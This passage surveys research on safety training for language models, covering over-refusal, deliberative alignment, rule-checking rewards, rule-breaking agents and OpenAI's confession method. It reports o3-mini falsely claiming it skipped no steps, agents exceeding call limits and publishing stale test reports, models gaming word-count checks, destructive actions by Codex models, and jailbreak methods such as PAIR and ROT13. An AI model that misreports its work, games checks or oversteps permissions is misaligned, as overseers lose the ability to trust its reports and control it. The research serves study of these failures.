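*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a model that handles both images and text for safety, and penalizes it for refusing harmless requests. When the penalty had almost the same weight as the reward, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers. The final version gave safety a much larger weight.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that the reasoning of four open models was often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made, rather than a way to judge whether the request was harmful. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Their method therefore rewards a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer.

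Kim and Kumar first applied the combined reward to the whole output. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. Training on one class of prompt had changed behaviour on another, as happened with correct and buggy programs in code review. They fixed the problem by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model then had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its class and size that they tested. However, its reasoning can contain harmful material, which is a risk wherever users can read it.

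The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones seems smaller in larger models, but it doesn't disappear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on harmless, harmful and borderline requests together. RL made the model specialised in safety refuse 8.3% more harmful requests, in relative terms, but comply with 10.5% fewer harmless ones. A later training stage reversed most of the drop in compliance and about half of the increase in refusals. In an earlier experiment, the developers increased the specialised model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing its data or training method. Over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

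## Deliberative alignment: a grader that reads the specification

With a rule-based reward, only the grader is given the rules, so the model has to infer from its scores what they require. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, such as o1. The grader that supplies the reward is also given the policy.

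### From the policy to the trained model

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own specification. The model receives a prompt with the relevant specification and writes a chain of thought and an answer. A grader that also has the specification scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the best.

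OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, each followed by reasoning that cites the specification and an answer that follows it. To reproduce this reasoning without seeing the specification, the model has to learn what it contains. In the last stage, RL, the model answers prompts without the specification, and the same grader scores its answers against the specification. Nobody writes example answers by hand. The reward therefore depends on how one model interprets the specification, and another grader might interpret it differently.

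If a developer keeps the policies in every prompt, the added length slows the model down, and the model may overlook the relevant rule, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) note in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The user told o1 to complete the request in plain text without printing the decoded message. In the encoded text, the user asked how to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message and considered the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested otherwise, and that the user was trying to trick it. It replied with a one-sentence refusal.

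In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark and on the harmless requests in XSTest. None of the other three models matched o1 on both. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a mostly favourable Astral Codex Ten blog post, points out that o1 still scored only about 95% on a fairly easy kind of test in OpenAI's graph. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the policy text from the other differences between o1 and those models, including o1's ability to reason at length.

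### What the grader can see

The grader judges both the chain of thought and the answer when it selects examples for fine-tuning, but during RL it sees only the prompt and the final reply. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, explains why in *deliberative alignment*. If RL penalises bad reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of its chain of thought and still act on it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils on written accounts of how they did their homework. The pupils said they had searched for original sources when they had used Wikipedia. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's safety and helpfulness graders for GPT-5 also see only the prompt and the final reply.

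When the reasoning is hidden, the grader can't tell whether the model describes its own work truthfully. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out a short factorisation program by hand on the number 6,340,427, without skipping steps, and then to say whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so a complete run would involve testing more than 1,800 divisors. In one example, the summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had noticed it skipped steps and decided to tell the user it hadn't.

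They argue that the reward could encourage this. Suppose the grader gives 1 to a reply that claims to have followed the instructions and has the right answer, 0 to the same claim with a wrong answer, and 0.6 to a reply that admits taking a shortcut. A false claim then has a higher expected reward than admitting the shortcut whenever the model is more than 60% sure of its answer. The experiments fit this pattern. A comment in the code implying that the number was prime made o3-mini more likely to claim falsely that it had checked everything.

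OpenAI trained o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, without the RL stage, so Halstead and Westover compared the two models on five versions of the prompt. According to their table, o1-preview admitted to skipping steps in 60 of 151 replies and lied about it in 61, while o1 admitted it in 3 of 150 and lied in 123. The rates of lying they quote in the text are much lower than those in the table. OpenAI may also have given o1 other training that o1-preview lacked, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence of the RL stage's effect.

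### Labels, text and technical violations

OpenAI justifies the method by arguing that labels are a poor way to teach a standard. In Constitutional AI, the written principles help produce comparisons between replies, but the trained model learns only from the comparisons. It has to infer the standard from examples, which takes a lot of data and can leave it with the wrong boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. Earlier models also had to answer difficult requests without first reasoning through them. A model that has learned the specification and can reason about it should do better on requests unlike those in its training, and OpenAI reports strong generalisation to such requests.

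Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well against jailbreaks and says the results beat his expectations. He objects to relying on it as the main way to align more capable models. He fears that OpenAI is heading towards alignment that consists of "avoiding technically breaking specified-in-English rules". A model can know the details of a rule without following it as its writers would want, and getting a model to follow fixed rules doesn't establish that they are the right rules. He compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. That is good advice if the person already shares your sense of what is right and the manual captures it, but otherwise studying the manual carefully could make matters worse.

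He also worries about using a model to judge outputs inside its own training loop, because an early mistake could become entrenched. A commenter on the post adds that a rule against causing some outcome gives no guidance on an action with a small chance of causing it, or on a choice between two forbidden actions.

A model that has learned the policy should handle unfamiliar requests better than one trained on labels if OpenAI is right. If Mowshowitz is right, it should do well where the rules clearly apply but badly on requests unlike anything they mention. Experiments with content policies can test only part of his objection, because he is also concerned about deception. A later use of the method, deliberative training against covert actions, is more relevant to that concern.

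Some evidence for his view comes from o3, which OpenAI trained by this method and which gave opposite responses to the blunt and technical versions of the pyrotechnics question. The excerpts of its reasoning that Yuan and colleagues published suggest that learning the policy text didn't help when nothing in the request prompted the model to recall it. For the blunt version, o3 recalled a policy on weapons instructions and applied it, but the excerpts for the technical version contain only plans for the calculation.

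For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the policy text as well as the reward. The old policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user seemed to want instructions. The new one depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give a working procedure. The fine-tuning examples also changed, from a choice between complying and refusing to a choice between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI kept the basic method, which suggests that at least some of the brittleness came from the content of the rules rather than from the practice of teaching rules.

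### Rules against cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared two ways of writing the policy, as a detailed code of rules covering twelve categories of hazard or as a short general principle with some worked cases. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A rule against generating cyberattacks would forbid this, while a model with relevant cases might consider whether the target is a controlled teaching site and whether the code could easily be used against real systems.

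They first put the rules or the cases in the prompt, without training. The detailed rules made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. Their effect on safety depended on the model. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it succeeds, the success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 44% with no safety instructions to 78% with the rules and 72% with the cases. Against Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, it fell from 84% to 56% with the rules and 48% with the cases. Cases did better than rules in every comparison, but under attack both usually made the Llama models less safe than no safety instructions did. The Deepthought result fits OpenAI's view that reasoning makes written policies useful, though it comes from only one reasoning model.

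The team then trained the two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests and removed the extra instructions from the prompt. The table shows how often attacks on StrongREJECT requests succeeded. PAP, the second attack, rewords the request persuasively and misrepresents its purpose.

| Training | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
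| Fine-tuning on a fixed refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning from cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| RL on reasoning from cases (CADA) | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases again beat detailed rules throughout, although the margin for Deepthought under PAIR is only about one point. Jin and colleagues think long lists of rules encourage rule-matching. A model looking for listed hazards may refuse a question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company" because of the word "eliminate", and it may miss a harmful request that isn't on the list. Mowshowitz predicted a similar failure. However, the evidence for this explanation comes from examples of the models' reasoning, not a separate experiment. The case-based prompt also replaced the long code with a short principle, so part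 of the benefit could come from having fewer instructions to follow.

The fixed refusal is relevant to OpenAI's argument against labels. In this small experiment, teaching models to give the same one-sentence answer to every harmful request, with no policy or reasoning, stopped more jailbreaks than reasoning from the rules did. But the models also began to refuse harmless requests indiscriminately, which made them much less helpful. The advantage of reasoning about the rules may be that it helps models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

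The last row shows results for case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), the team's RL method. Complying with a harmful request earns −1, a bare refusal 0 and a refusal with some reasoning 1. The reward doesn't check what the reasoning says, because the team found that reasoning attached to a correct refusal was usually sound. Every training request deserved a refusal, so a model could have earned the maximum reward by refusing everything with some reasoning. Yet the share of XSTest requests that the models answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a KL penalty and the higher reward for explained refusals. They did not run the same RL with detailed rules, so we can't tell from the last row how much of the final improvement comes from the cases.

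Lawyers have long used precedents to settle what a vague rule means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that a model treat decided cases as fixed and work out the underlying principle from them. Suppose two cases are identical except that one involves a minor and the other an adult, and people decide them differently. The model can then learn that age matters there and apply the distinction to new situations. Someone still has to decide the cases, and a model could draw the wrong principle from them, just as it can from labels.

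*ESSA*, a later method, still uses written rules but is meant to make them shorter and more relevant. For each combination of subject and task, a language model repeatedly revises a compact set of rules under a fixed hierarchy of general priorities. Training on reasoning from these rules improved several safety measures and had small, mixed effects on general ability. A developer can also teach a model the reasons behind a specification, which may help the model apply it where neither the rules nor the cases give an answer.

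### How little data it takes

Open replications suggest that a model can learn to reason about a policy from few examples. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving about 41,000. They wrote policies for eight categories, gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the matching policy, and collected its reasoning and answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, for citing only relevant rules and for sound reasoning. The team kept the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three, then reduced these to 1,000 while preserving a spread of sources and categories.

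Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples, with no RL, raised the safety of five open reasoning models by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of safe replies rose from 55.7% to 94.6% after about 45 minutes of training on eight graphics cards. These models had little prior safety training, so they had a lot of room to improve. The benchmarks tested responses to harmful requests and did not measure over-refusal.

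The result still supports OpenAI's claim about data efficiency. SafeChain, an earlier dataset of 40,000 examples with reasoning, had a limited effect on safety. Wang and colleagues attribute their success mainly to reasoning grounded in the policies and to strict filtering. They also found that models without prior training in reasoning benefited less and were more likely to lose other abilities.

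### What the base model keeps

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six ordinary instruction-following models on the output of seven reasoning models, the teachers, using the 41,000 instructions that Wang and colleagues had collected. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not always produce safer students. A weak teacher could also do serious damage, as when a student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general ability after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

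The training did protect substantially against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. These reductions are larger than those Jin and colleagues got from training on detailed rules, perhaps because the dataset was much larger, and they support OpenAI's side of the dispute.

But the students' safety was unreliable. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had led to an unsafe reply led to safe ones more than half the time. The student's internal activations were also more similar to the original model's at the end of an unsafe reply than at the end of a safe one. The students had apparently learned to reason about safety without fully losing their earlier behaviour.

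To test whether this similarity was useful, the team chose from each group of eight the reply whose activations were least like the original model's. This cut the attack success rate on three benchmarks by 28% to 35% in relative terms. After a further stage of RL, the same selection still cut it by 22% to 48%, so RL had not removed the problem. The selection also lowered scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests by about 5% to 11%.

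Similarity to the original model predicts unsafe replies well, but it doesn't prove that the original model caused them. All the students also learned from a different model. OpenAI's models learned from reasoning written by a model of the same kind, so they may retain less of their earlier behaviour.

### Judging an answer and writing one

The models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested gave safer answers after training but did not get better at judging whether answers were safe. They had the safety specification in the prompt when they judged, so lack of access to the rules does not explain the result. A model that has learned a safety policy should be able to recognise an answer that breaks it, so the result supports Mowshowitz's distinction between compliance and understanding. However, the training rewarded safe answers without requiring the models to assess them.

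Their remedy, SInternal, trains a model to assess its own answers before any RL. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 explained whether each one complied with the specification. For harmful prompts, the team kept one safe and one unsafe answer wherever the model had produced both, so that it would learn the boundary between them from its own answers. They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 of these assessments, without any examples of how to reply.

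The models nevertheless gave safer replies afterwards, including to kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, and began to check their answers for safety in their reasoning without being asked. SInternal was also a better starting point for RL than ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The method makes the model read the specification as a grader would, and its results are some of the better evidence for OpenAI's idea that reasoning about a specification generalises.

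## Rules that a program can check: formats, permissions and budgets

A grader has to interpret a safety policy, but some rules need almost no interpretation, so a program can check them. For example, it can count the words in a reply, or count an agent's calls to an outside service and compare the total with the agent's limit. If a model trained on such rules still behaves badly, it is rarely because the grader misread a rule.

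### Word counts and required phrases

The simplest rules concern the form of a reply. IFEval, a test from 2023, adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as a maximum number of sentences. It has 25 types of constraint, each checked by a short Python function. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had overfitted to those 25 types. They wrote IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

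The team then used GRPO to train models on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench. The reward depended only on which constraints a reply met. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Some of what it learned applied to unfamiliar constraints, but it still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. Models did better after training on several constraints per request. They did worse when the numbers in training and testing never overlapped, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Newer models do much better on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

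Meeting the constraints made the answers worse. The Tulu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, although its mathematics and general-knowledge scores fell by just over two points at most. In one example, a user asked for the best price for potted flowers, in an answer with certain keywords and at least 972 words. An over-trained model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

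Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this effect in five model set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27% to 45%, but average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. In one test, the user asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. The model gave a sound explanation within that limit before RL, but after RL its whole reply was "config", which also met the limit.

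Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because the judge valued depth and some constraints leave little room for it. But the reply "config" was avoidable, since the same model had already produced a good answer that met the constraint. Much larger models give such replies too. When a request required exactly five numbers in the answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2 for quality, compared with 9.3 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

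One remedy is to reward the quality of the answer as well. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus when a preference reward model gave a good score to a reply that met the constraints, and a deduction when the model did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a pass-or-fail check of whether the reply does what the user wanted.

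Yoon and colleagues avoid a second model. They calculate the probability that the original model assigns to a reply given the request without the constraints, and compare it with the probabilities of two replies that the original model wrote before RL, one with the constraints in the request and one without. A reply that meets constraints earns a bonus if its probability falls between those two. It earns nothing if its probability is higher than both, because rewarding probability directly had led a model to repeat itself. This method kept average quality at 4.6 and raised the IFBench score to 35%. This method and the preference bonus each lost more than half of the improvement in compliance. Much of that improvement had therefore probably come from replies that met the constraints but answered the request less well.

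### Conflicting instructions

A user who sets a word limit is also the person who made the request, and can complain if the answer is useless. But in a deployed system, instructions come from several parties, who may want different things. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the system message first, then the developer, then the user, and finally tool outputs such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to respect this order in *IH-Challenge*, using only Python programs to grade the hierarchy tasks.

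Each task has a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini. The checking program uses only the high-priority rule, so it stays valid whatever the attacker writes.

Training on rules that a program can check raised average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those tests need a language model as grader, such as one in which a tutor may give hints but must not reveal the answer. The training therefore also helped with rules that no program can check. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

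A model can easily game this reward by refusing whenever a password or PIN comes up. To prevent that, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that the attacker had reworded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal was 83.1% instead of 95.0%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. Even with them, the trained model won 66% of comparisons with o1 on ordinary chat questions, compared with 71% for GPT-5-Mini.

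### Reading compliance from a log

An agent's final reply doesn't show how the agent did the work. For example, a medical agent may recommend a suitable drug without making the required check for contraindications. The log of its tool calls records whether it made that check.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses procedures in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying the order in which events must happen. A rule might require the agent to give a citation at some point after every search. A program checks the log of a run against each rule, and the compliance score is the weighted share of rules satisfied. If three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks only the rule with weight 1, the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

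Elkoussy and Perez made this score half of the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. The other half came from the answer's correctness and the log's similarity to a reference run. On kinds of procedure left out of training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. In these tasks, however, the agent reaches the right answer by following the procedure, so the parts of the reward support each other and compliance is easier to teach than it would be if breaking the rule earned more reward.

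### When breaking the rule pays

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built more than 800 tasks for agents, many of them with such a conflict. In one family, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or by calling an external service, and the instructions limit the total number of calls. The tools don't enforce the limit, so the agent can exceed it and complete more jobs. In another family, the agent repairs a piece of software and publishes a test report. The report must apply to the current version, but the interface also lets the agent publish an old passing report.

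A conflict task must meet two conditions. First, the agent must be able to reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, so that a violation can't be excused by the task being impossible. Second, at least one run that breaks a rule must earn more task reward than every run that follows all the rules. Shen establishes the first condition by completing a compliant run with the agent's own tools. Shen establishes the second by calculating the highest reward a compliant run can earn, or an upper limit on it, and completing a rule-breaking run that earns more.

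Suppose the best compliant run earns 0.6 and the best violating run earns 0.9. A model trained on task reward alone has a reason to break the rule. Now subtract a penalty λ from any run whose log contains a violation. The best violating run earns 0.9 − λ, so compliance is the better choice only when

λ > 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Suppose the best response that breaks a rule earns a reward of 0.9 before any penalty, and the best response that follows the rule earns 0.6. With a penalty of 0.2, the violation still earns more, at 0.7. A penalty of 0.3 makes the two rewards equal, and a penalty of 1 reduces the violation's reward to −0.1. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the two original rewards to make compliance the better option, however serious or trivial the violation is.

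This rule compares the best possible runs, but GRPO compares the runs the model produces. Suppose the model's compliant runs average only 0.4 while its violations earn 0.9. A penalty of 0.4 satisfies the rule, but the violations still earn 0.5, so training favours them. Shen used a penalty of 1, which leaves a wide margin because the task rewards reported in the paper lie between 0 and 1. In one billing workflow, the gap between the best compliant run and a violating run was only 0.04 (0.87 against 0.91).

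The penalty applies if the agent broke a rule at any point, even if it later corrected the mistake. For example, an agent that publishes an out-of-date report is penalized even if it then replaces the report.

### More work, or only a higher score

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, once on task reward alone and once with the penalty. The table gives results for the tasks with external calls. A "profitable" violation is a run that breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant run could. The real work score comes from a separate check of what the agent completed and has a maximum of 1.

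| | Before RL | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited calls: runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Limited calls: profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Limited calls: task completed, no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Limited calls: real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Higher limit: real work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained on task reward did more real work under both limits, but under the lower one, much of the extra work came from calls it had no permission to make. The reward measured output correctly but did not measure whether calls were permitted. A developer who checked only the quality of the work would see steady progress.

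On the software-repair tasks, the model published invalid evidence or otherwise broke the rules in 1 of 48 attempts before RL and in all 48 after training on task reward. The reported score approached its maximum, while real repair fell from 0.93 to 0.21 even on versions of the tasks with looser rules. An independent check of the software would expose this problem. The violations also come close to dishonesty, because anyone who takes an old report of a pass as evidence about the current version will believe something false.

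In both families the instructions stated the rules, so the model did not break them for lack of information.

Mixing in ordinary tasks, which contained no conflict, delayed the violations but did not prevent them. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable violations on Shen's external-call tasks was 18.8% when 25% of the training tasks contained a conflict and 81.3% when all of them did. But when Shen continued training on a 25% mixture to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts.

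### What the penalty teaches

The model trained with the penalty did slightly more real work within the lower limit than the original model, so it was not avoiding the penalty by doing very little. It also used the extra calls when the limit rose. In one pair of runs on the same task, it made 9 calls under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one, its real work increased from 0.708 to 1, and it broke no rule in either run.

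The lesson also applied to another kind of rule. Shen tested the models trained on external calls and resource budgets on release tasks, in which the owner changes the rules about evidence or approval partway through. After such a change, a model could deliver a correct product with an outdated report. The table shows how often each model finished the task without a violation.

| Release tasks | Before RL | Task reward only | With the penalty |
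|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rules change (32 new tasks) | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Evidence rules and permissions both change (32 new tasks) | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Changing evidence, in a warehouse | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| Changing evidence, in public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

In the first row, the model trained with the penalty scores 36 points higher than the model trained on task reward alone and 22 points higher than the original model. The first gap is larger because task reward alone made the model worse. Training on tasks where resource violations earned more reward made it more careless about evidence, even though those tasks did not involve rules about evidence. All three models did the full real work on both sets of 32 tasks, so a test of the finished product would not have separated them.

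The benefit was smaller when both kinds of change occurred at once, and the model trained with the penalty still failed to finish cleanly in 28 of 64 attempts. Transfer from software repair to resource budgets was weaker still. On new budget tasks, the model trained with the penalty exceeded the budget in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model, although fewer of its violations were profitable. The model trained on task reward alone exceeded the budget in 46.

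Applying the penalty late helped much less. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and trained it further, either on task reward or with the penalty. On the external-call tasks, the first version broke rules in 44 of 48 attempts and the second in 34 of 48 (71%). The model that had the penalty from the start broke them in 8%, although the two comparisons used different sets of attempts. GRPO's arithmetic may be part of the reason, because the penalty cancels out in any group where every run breaks a rule, but Shen did not test this.

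All of these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model may start with fewer violations, or it may find subtler ways to break the rules, and Shen leaves open which effect would be larger.

### Boundaries that the log misses

Shen's checks could recognise every violation of the stated rules because Shen had designed the tasks around them. For example, the log counts calls across all accounts, so an agent gains nothing by switching accounts. Developers who train agents in realistic software rarely have such a complete list of what the agent must not do.

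*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests the checkers of two benchmarks that researchers also use for RL. Abrich added unrequested changes to correct runs. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, one task is to send payment requests to three colleagues who owe money for a dinner. The checker passed a run that sent one of them the request twice. In WorkArena, which uses office software, when the checker ran once after the agent submitted the form, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Both checkers rejected runs in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value, except where a default value happened to make the result correct.

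Abrich designed these changes after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't indicate how often agents make such mistakes, but 29 failed attempts in AppWorld's own baseline runs did contain the same payment request twice. Training on this checker would neither encourage nor correct duplicates, because a run earns the full reward with or without one. Adding one count to the tests for each affected type of task caught all six duplicates that had passed, and still accepted every correct run.

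Gaps of this kind matter more when a violation increases the reward. If a log check catches a violation with probability d and the penalty is λ, the average penalty is dλ. When violating adds 0.3 to the reward and the penalty is 1, the check needs to catch only a little over 30% of violations to remove the advantage, provided it misses them at random. If it always misses one kind of violation, that kind carries no penalty, and training will favour it once the model happens to try it.

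OpenAI has used a similar reward to train a commercial product. Its Codex models, which write software, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During RL, a simulated user made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. That reward covers one kind of damage. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to treat any action as allowed unless its instructions clearly forbade it. In OpenAI's simulations, it took destructive actions 0.019% of the time, about six times as often as GPT-5.5.

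## Rewarding an honest report after the task: OpenAI's confessions

A program that checks an agent's log can find only the kinds of violation its designer thought of. The model that did the work may have information the log lacks, such as whether it guessed a figure or skipped a step. OpenAI has tried rewarding models for disclosing such things in a confession, a second output written after the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a first test on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

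### Two outputs, two rewards

After the model answers, it receives a system message with instructions to write a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A grader then scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The grader receives the request, the answer and the report, but not the chain of thought.

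This score affects only the report's reward. The answer gets a separate reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and nothing the model admits can lower it. A model that cheats on a coding test and says so keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in.

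The grader has no list of the model's actual violations. OpenAI points out that a developer with such a list could simply penalise the violations. Because the method doesn't need one, developers can ask for confessions in any RL task, not only in tasks built to tempt the model into misbehaving. Barak and colleagues hope to use confessions throughout OpenAI's RL training, so that training for honesty grows along with training for ability.

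### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while cheating passes 50% of the time. The reward for the answer then favours cheating. The reward for the report depends instead on how often the grader accepts what the report says. If the grader would accept a false denial half the time, a model that has cheated earns more reward on average by admitting it, as long as the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

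The table uses these figures and assumes that the grader accepts 90% of honest reports.

| Answer | Report | Answer reward | Report reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | Honest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheating | False denial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheating | Honest admission | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If the model lost its answer reward for admitting to cheating, the last row would total only 0.9 and denial would earn more, so OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate. But confessions don't discourage the cheating itself. An honest report earns 0.9 whether or not the model cheated, so cheating still adds 0.4.

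The argument depends on the grader accepting true admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: a model that cheated deliberately can show how it did so, and a grader can check one specific claim more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. A lie, however, has to be consistent with everything the grader can see.

These reasons are weaker for subtle misconduct. In an online discussion of the post, one critic imagined a model that had tampered with a measurement in a way the grader would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model explained the tampering, the grader might misunderstand and mark the report down, say 5% of the time. A full admission would then succeed 95% of the time, while a report that mentioned only a few trivial faults would succeed 99.9% of the time.

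The critic suggested a large bonus for the most serious accurate admission. Barak replied that OpenAI was working on a heavy penalty for omissions and on giving the grader more computing power than the model. In the critic's example, where the chance of detection is 0.1%, a penalty alone would need to be about 49 times the ordinary reward to make admission the better choice.

### Training against a grader that can't count

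To test the argument, OpenAI used a weak grader for both answers and reports. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. In the English version of one example, a letter from a chef who is trying tennis, a 20-word sentence ends with "(12)".

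During training, the grader got worse at spotting answers that broke the word limits. Yet the model's reports, trained with the same grader, became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to meet the limits. In the chef example, it reported that it had labelled the sentences with the right numbers but had not met them. Its reports were also usually accurate when the answer did meet the limits, so it wasn't just confessing to everything.

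The team did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed. Barak expects accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the reports might have improved anyway. He bases this tentative guess on unpublished experiments with models that learned to cheat at coding.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and that differed from those in its training. On average, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. That figure is low partly because the model often behaved well. Mitra (2026), in *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, reports that the model admitted about 74% of its misbehaviour on average. The table uses Mitra's figures for eight of the twelve tests. The last column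 is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the model did not admit.

| Test | Replies with misbehaviour | Share admitted | Misbehaviour not admitted, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cheating on an impossible task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks | 19.7% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| Hallucination, people | 38.0% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| Hallucination, general knowledge | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
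| Other breaches of the instruction hierarchy | 17.1% | 80.4% | 3.4% |
| Covert rule-breaking | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

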